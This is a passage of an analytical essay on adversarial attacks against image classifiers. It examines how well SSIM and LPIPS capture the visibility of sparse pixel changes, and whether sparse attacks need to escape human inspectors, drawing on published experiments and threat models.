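The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual constants are a = 0.0001 and b = 0.0009, which keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

Suppose a window has 8 by 8 pixels, all with equal weight, and one pixel brightens by 0.5. (The original method uses larger windows and gives more weight to pixels near the centre.) In the flat patch, every pixel starts at 0.5. In the textured patch, half the pixels are at 0.25 and half at 0.75, in no regular order.

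| Quantity | Flat patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the pixel | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Means, before and after | 0.500, 0.508 | 0.500, 0.508 |
| Variances, before and after | 0, 0.0038 | 0.0625, 0.0624 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.0605 |
| Brightness factor | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Contrast and structure factor | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| SSIM | 0.19 | 0.97 |

Within a single window, SSIM reproduces masking very well. A white speck on plain grey brings the score close to zero, while a change of the same magnitude barely lowers the score in a textured area, where the altered pixel looks like many others.

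Averaging then removes most of this information. If the window slides one pixel at a time over a plain grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it takes 47,089 positions, and only 64 of them include the speck. The picture's score is

1 − 64 × (1 − 0.19) / 47,089 ≈ 0.999.

The same speck on a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail gives 0.917, because there are only 625 positions. The speck is equally conspicuous in both pictures when they are viewed at the same number of pixels per degree.

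Like PSNR, the average can wrongly score faint noise as worse than a speck. If every pixel of the larger grey picture randomly moves up or down by one level out of 255, SSIM is about 0.983, worse than the white speck's score. Diluting small changes by averaging is probably one reason SSIM poorly matched the differences people noticed in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

Reporting the lowest window score as well as the average would reveal the speck, but with equal weights, a window's score still would not depend on how its pixels are arranged. If the textured patch were a regular checkerboard, flipping one square would still give a score of 0.97, even though that square would break the pattern and be easy to notice.

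### LPIPS and human judgements of attacks

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two pictures. Despite its name, it is a distance, so identical pictures score 0. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each feature that the layer detects.
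2. Scale each list so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Divide the values in each layer by √(w × h), where w and h are the layer's width and height.
4. Join the values from all layers into one long list per picture, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

The original version also weights the features to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because the measure works well without them.

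The scaling in step 2 can produce masking. Suppose a layer has two features and a speck adds 1 to the second. If the surroundings produce a weak response of (0.5, 0), the speck changes it to (0.5, 1), and the distance between the two scaled lists is 1.05. If a strong texture produces (5, 0), the speck changes it to (5, 1), and the distance is only 0.20.

Step 3, however, spreads the effect of a speck over the whole picture, much as averaging does in SSIM. If a speck changes 9 positions in a 55 by 55 layer, it adds about 1/336 as much to the squared distance as the same change at all 3,025 positions. Later layers may partly offset this because each of their positions responds to a larger part of the picture.

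To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk an original photograph and an altered one, one after the other. Each appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and people said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People called exact copies different only 4.1% of the time.

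The altered photographs came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two attacks limited the L2 or L∞ size of the change, and three altered the JPEG compression data, shifted parts of the picture or recoloured it. The last two searched for changes that caused errors while staying within a limit on LPIPS distance. Attacks that were more visible to people tended to have a larger average LPIPS distance, with a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used the best network. L2 distance correlated less closely with visibility than LPIPS did, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

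The relationship also held for the two attacks designed around LPIPS, which is reassuring because an attack that optimises a measure tends to exploit its errors. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so errors on individual pictures can cancel out. A measure could rank the attacks almost perfectly and still miss the visible speck that an attack leaves in the sky of one photograph in twenty.

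None of the seven attacks changed only a few pixels, so the result can't be assumed to hold for sparse perturbations without a similar test that varies the number of changed pixels, the magnitude of the changes and the background. If people noticed sparse changes more often than dense ones with the same LPIPS distance, a limit on LPIPS would be too loose for sparse attacks. The similarity scores in *XSPA* are also computed, so they too may not reflect how often people notice sparse changes.

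### People inside the search

A search can also use people's judgments instead of a formula for visibility. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws a set of candidate pictures at random, keeps the best few, and draws the next set from a distribution shifted towards them. The method requires only a selection of the best candidates, not a score for each one, so a person can do the selecting.

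The program blacks out every candidate picture that the classifier still labels correctly. The person then picks the remaining pictures that look most like the original. In one version, the person chose two of four pictures in each of 180 rounds, and in another, five of twenty in each of three rounds.

To check whether the result depends on who is choosing, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 people ten photographs and asked them to pick the five pictures closest to each from a set of up to twenty. They also selected the five with the smallest total change, as measured by L1 distance. The L1 selection differed from the group average by 1.18 pictures, compared with 0.73 for a typical participant.

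By these figures, two participants agreed on about 4.2 of their five pictures, while L1 and a participant agreed on about 3.8. The gap is less than half a picture, and with only ten photographs and no significance test, it is weak evidence that L1 misjudges similarity.

The experiment provides even less evidence about L0, because the search could alter every pixel. A more relevant test would use candidates with the same small number of altered pixels, but in different colours and places, since their L0 distances would be equal. Even then, people would only be choosing the closest of the pictures on offer, all of which might be visibly altered. Salamati and colleagues report that the pictures chosen by people looked better than those selected using L1, but this was their own subjective judgement, and they did not measure whether viewers could detect the changes.

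## Whether a sparse attack has to go unseen

Hiding sparse changes helps an attacker only if someone might otherwise notice them. Sen and colleagues point out that the usual requirement that changes be small assumes an "inspector" who stops suspicious pictures before they reach the classifier. Many systems have no inspector, and researchers disagree about whether an attack that anyone can see still counts as an adversarial example.

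### An argument from the definition

The case against visible sparse changes has two premises:

- An adversarial example must escape human notice.
- Large changes to isolated pixels do not escape human notice.

If both are true, pictures with such changes are not adversarial examples, however badly the classifier mislabels them.

Common definitions of an adversarial example do not require that people miss the change. Gilmer and colleagues note that the literature has no consistent definition, and they count any input an attacker designed to make a model err. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, use the same definition and say that people commonly misunderstand it as requiring imperceptibility. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and the definition, so the papers are not independent evidence of usage. But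 the formal definition, which sets a threshold on a distance, doesn't mention people either. If the distance is L0 and the threshold is three pixels, three white pixels in a blue sky are within that threshold.

Elsayed and colleagues also give a reason for leaving visibility out. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples could fool people, and none could if they had to be imperceptible, because a change that makes someone say "dog" instead of "cat" has altered what that person perceives. This is a good objection to requiring that an altered picture be indistinguishable from its original. It does not rule out requiring only that people who see the altered picture without the original cannot detect the change. The digits that Sharif and colleagues edited by hand probably meet this weaker requirement, since people confidently misread them and had little reason to suspect an edit.

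The other premise, that people notice large isolated changes, is true of many pictures but not all. Participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues often missed a single altered red value.

"Escape notice" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means that nobody can tell the altered picture from the original, most large isolated changes probably fail, but few attackers need to meet that standard. If it means that nobody becomes suspicious, the requirement is reasonable for some attacks, but nobody has shown that isolated specks arouse suspicion. A researcher can still reserve the term for invisible changes, but visible ones would then need another name, and the classifier would still get those pictures wrong.

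### What the number of changed values measures

Cinà and colleagues, who developed the σ-zero attack, reject the idea that sparse attacks must be invisible. In an appendix to their preprint, they write that people can clearly see L0 perturbations, and they call it "a common misconception" that such perturbations are meant to be indistinguishable. They say the purpose is to show whether, and to what extent, changing a few input values can fool a model. Their paper dates from 2024, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

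On this view, L0 size measures how sensitive a classifier is. σ-zero needed to change a median of 5 colour values to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier, out of about 150,000 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A decision that five values can overturn depends far too much on those values, whether or not anyone can see the change. The change must still preserve the true label, because if it turned a cat into a dog, the new answer would be correct. Changing five colour values can hardly alter what a photograph shows, but changing a few dozen pixels can turn one handwritten digit into another.

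The number of values an attack changes is an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because it also depends on how well the attack searches. Cinà and colleagues compared eight attacks of this type on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Two fooled it on only 56% and 15% of the images. The other six succeeded on at least 99.9%, but their median numbers of changed colour values ranged from 11 to 90. The true median minimum is therefore at most 11 and may be lower. Different attacks also found different vulnerable regions in the same picture, so the pixels one attack changes are not necessarily the only sensitive ones.

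A lower median does not always mean that a classifier is more sensitive to attack, because the medians also include images that it mislabels without any attack, which count as needing zero changes. One ImageNet classifier, trained to resist small changes to every pixel, had a median of 3, compared with 5 for the ordinary classifier, but its normal accuracy is only about 63%, compared with 77%. When the attack could change at most 24 values, the classifier trained to resist small changes made fewer errors than the ordinary one, 76.9% compared with 82.6%.

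### What the attacker may do and who is watching

Gilmer and colleagues ask two questions about any proposed attack: what may the attacker submit, and does a person see it? Besides indistinguishable perturbations, content-preserving perturbations and non-suspicious inputs, they describe two freer kinds of attack. In a content-constrained attack, the attacker can make the input from scratch as long as it carries certain content, such as an advertisement. In an unconstrained attack, anything that fools the system will do. Their examples include people with very different attitudes to the attacker:

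| Attacker's aim | Who sees the input | What the input must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | viewers who want to watch it | remain watchable |
| Post a compromising picture of someone past a website's filter | other users, who are neutral | clearly show that person |
| Get an advertisement past a spam filter | the recipient | deliver the message |
| Get a banned person past face-recognition cameras | guards looking for suspicious behaviour | look like a real, mostly uncovered face |
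| Unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition | nobody | fool the phone |

Only the guards make it necessary to avoid suspicion, and even they do not compare the disguised face with the original one.

Spammers have used visible noise for years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their messages inside attached pictures, which text filters could not read. When filters began extracting text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise. Recipients could see the noise but could still read the advertisement.

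Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to use indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. They describe their scenarios as sketches, and their search dates from 2018, so it does not rule out such a case. They also accept that less noticeable changes can help an attacker, because the attack may be easier to deny or usable for longer.

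In some popular examples, invisibility would not protect the attacker, because the wrong output would reveal the attack. Researchers have suggested that a driver could alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives a ticket can challenge it. Others have suggested altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the cheque with the transaction will see the error and can have the payment reversed.

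Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which is easier and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also tested visible changes on the MNIST classifier that then best resisted small changes to every pixel. They changed the background as much as they liked but stayed more than two pixels away from the bright parts of the digit. The digits remained readable, but the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

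These attacks are large by every measure, including L0. This raises a problem for sparse attacks, because an attacker who doesn't need to hide usually has no reason to change only a few pixels. Limiting the number of pixels makes sense if the attacker can reach only a few or if each change carries a penalty, and Gilmer and colleagues mention work on spam filters that gives a realistic justification for the limit. Cinà and colleagues call L0 attacks both a relevant threat model and a way to study sensitivity. The second claim is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what a real attacker would do.

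### Four cases

Suppose a classifier blocks prohibited photographs on a website, and nobody looks at a picture before it goes online. The attacker's change only has to be label-preserving, so the attacker can cover the photograph with magenta specks as long as the intended audience can still recognise what it shows. Users may report the picture later, but they will do so because of its content rather than the specks.

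Software is a greater risk to this attacker than people are, since a median filter can remove isolated specks before the image reaches the classifier. The site may also ban anyone who submits a prohibited picture, in which case the number of tries matters more than visibility. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, the black-box attack Sparse-RS averaged about 390 queries per photograph against an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

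When a moderator sees a single picture briefly, the visibility of a sparse attack matters only if the picture itself looks acceptable. A moderator who recognises a prohibited photograph will remove it with or without specks. But suppose a seller wants a photograph of an ordinary bag to appear in searches for another product, and a moderator approves each photograph before a classifier sorts it. The change then has to be undetectable without the original, or the moderator has to see it and dismiss it. The photograph can still be distinguishable from the original, because the moderator has nothing to compare it with.

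A brief look makes a speck easier to miss, but it can also affect what people think the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a sixteenth of a second, each followed by high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The pictures contained dense changes of 32 levels, which were noticeable but did not change what people saw when they had unlimited time. In the brief viewing, the changes influenced people's answers. The experiment shows only that a change can be label-preserving at one viewing time and not at another. It did not test sparse changes, and a moderator usually looks for longer.

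An analyst may have the original image, as when an insurance investigator compares a submitted photograph with the copy on the customer's phone. If the investigator compares them by eye, the attack goes unnoticed only if the two look identical. Subtracting one file from the other reveals every changed value, even a change of one level that the eye would miss. Compression complicates subtraction because it slightly alters most of the values in a file. Faint dense changes may blend in with these differences, but a few very large ones will probably stand out.

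When faulty pixels or dirt on a camera cause the perturbation, there is no attacker and nothing to hide. Visibility is useful, because an operator who sees specks can clean the lens or replace the sensor. The faults have to preserve the label only in the sense that the scene stays recognisable, since otherwise nobody could expect the classifier to get it right.

An unrestricted L0 attack, which Croce and Hein compare to such faults, tests only the worst case. It searches each picture for the most harmful positions, while a faulty pixel stays in the same place from one picture to the next. To estimate how often real faults cause errors, an engineer would have to place them at random and keep them there for a series of pictures. Scattered pixels are also a poor model of dirt, which tends to cover connected areas.

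### When an inspector can stop the attack

Croce and Hein developed their hidden attack because ordinary sparse changes are often clearly visible and so, at least in some cases, easy to detect. They consider changes that are both sparse and imperceptible a much more realistic threat. They are right to worry about visibility if a careful person checks each picture before the classifier's answer takes effect. If that person never sees the answer, they can detect the attack only by noticing the changes in the picture.

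Hiding the changes makes a sparse attack less likely to fool the classifier. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, a visible attack that changed up to ten pixels fooled an ordinary classifier on about 97.5% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The two hidden attacks, σ-PGD and σ-CornerSearch, succeeded on about 69% and 41%. Hiding is still worthwhile if an inspector would stop enough of the visibly altered pictures. If the inspector stops a share s of them and none with hidden changes, the visible attack succeeds with probability 0.975 × (1 − s). σ-PGD then does better if s is above about 29%, and σ-CornerSearch does better if s is above about 58%. Both thresholds rise if the inspector also catches some hidden changes, and nobody has measured how often people do.

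An attacker who submits many pictures has another reason to make the changes hard to notice, even if inspections are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1% of all uploads at random and an attacker submits 100 altered pictures. If the reviewer recognises every altered picture they check, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, the chance falls to about 18%. Making the changes harder to notice therefore helps the attacker even if they are not completely invisible, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' view that some attacks benefit from being less distinguishable.

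An attacker who can choose the picture may still have better options than hiding the changes. They could start with a detailed picture, in which changes are harder to see, or make no changes at all. Gilmer and colleagues call the second option the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. The ordinary ImageNet classifier in the σ-zero experiments mislabels about 23% of photographs without any attack, and an inspector has no changes to find in them. But the test set attack doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular picture to receive a particular wrong label. Hidden sparse changes are therefore most useful to attackers who have such a specific aim and also face an inspector.

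Croce and Hein's claim of realism does not extend to accidental faults. A dead pixel is black, and in a bright area that is a larger change than the σ-map allows. The unrestricted attack is therefore a better model of a damaged camera. Requiring the changes to be hidden makes sense only when the attacker is deliberate.

### Specks that people see and dismiss

If a moderator sees a speck, takes it for dust and approves the picture, the attack succeeds just as it would if the moderator had missed the speck. Approving the picture may even be sensible if harmless specks are far more common than attacks. In an invented example, a website receives 50,000 photographs with harmless specks and 100 with specks from an attack. A moderator who rejected every photograph with specks would reject 50,100, and only 0.2% of those would be attacks. If only 100 photographs had harmless specks, half of the rejected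 ones would be attacks, and checking for specks would be well worth the effort.

The difference between missing a speck and dismissing it matters once people learn about the attack. Moderators who saw the specks but dismissed them can start rejecting images with specks as soon as someone warns them. Those who never saw the specks would have to search more carefully, and might still miss them.

A researcher could test whether moderators dismiss specks by using the approval task that never mentions alterations. Each photograph would have an unaltered version, one with a sparse perturbation, and one with marks from real dust or a faulty sensor. Each moderator would see only one version of each photograph. Comparing responses to the last two versions would show whether people treat planted specks differently from natural ones.

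The main result would be the approval rate. Only a drop matters, because a higher approval rate for altered pictures would not hurt the attacker. If moderators approve 98% of the unaltered photographs, the researcher would need about 840 independent decisions on each version to have a 90% chance of ruling out a drop of more than two percentage points, assuming the specks make no difference. Repeating the test with moderators who have been warned about planted pixels would show whether the attack still works on them.
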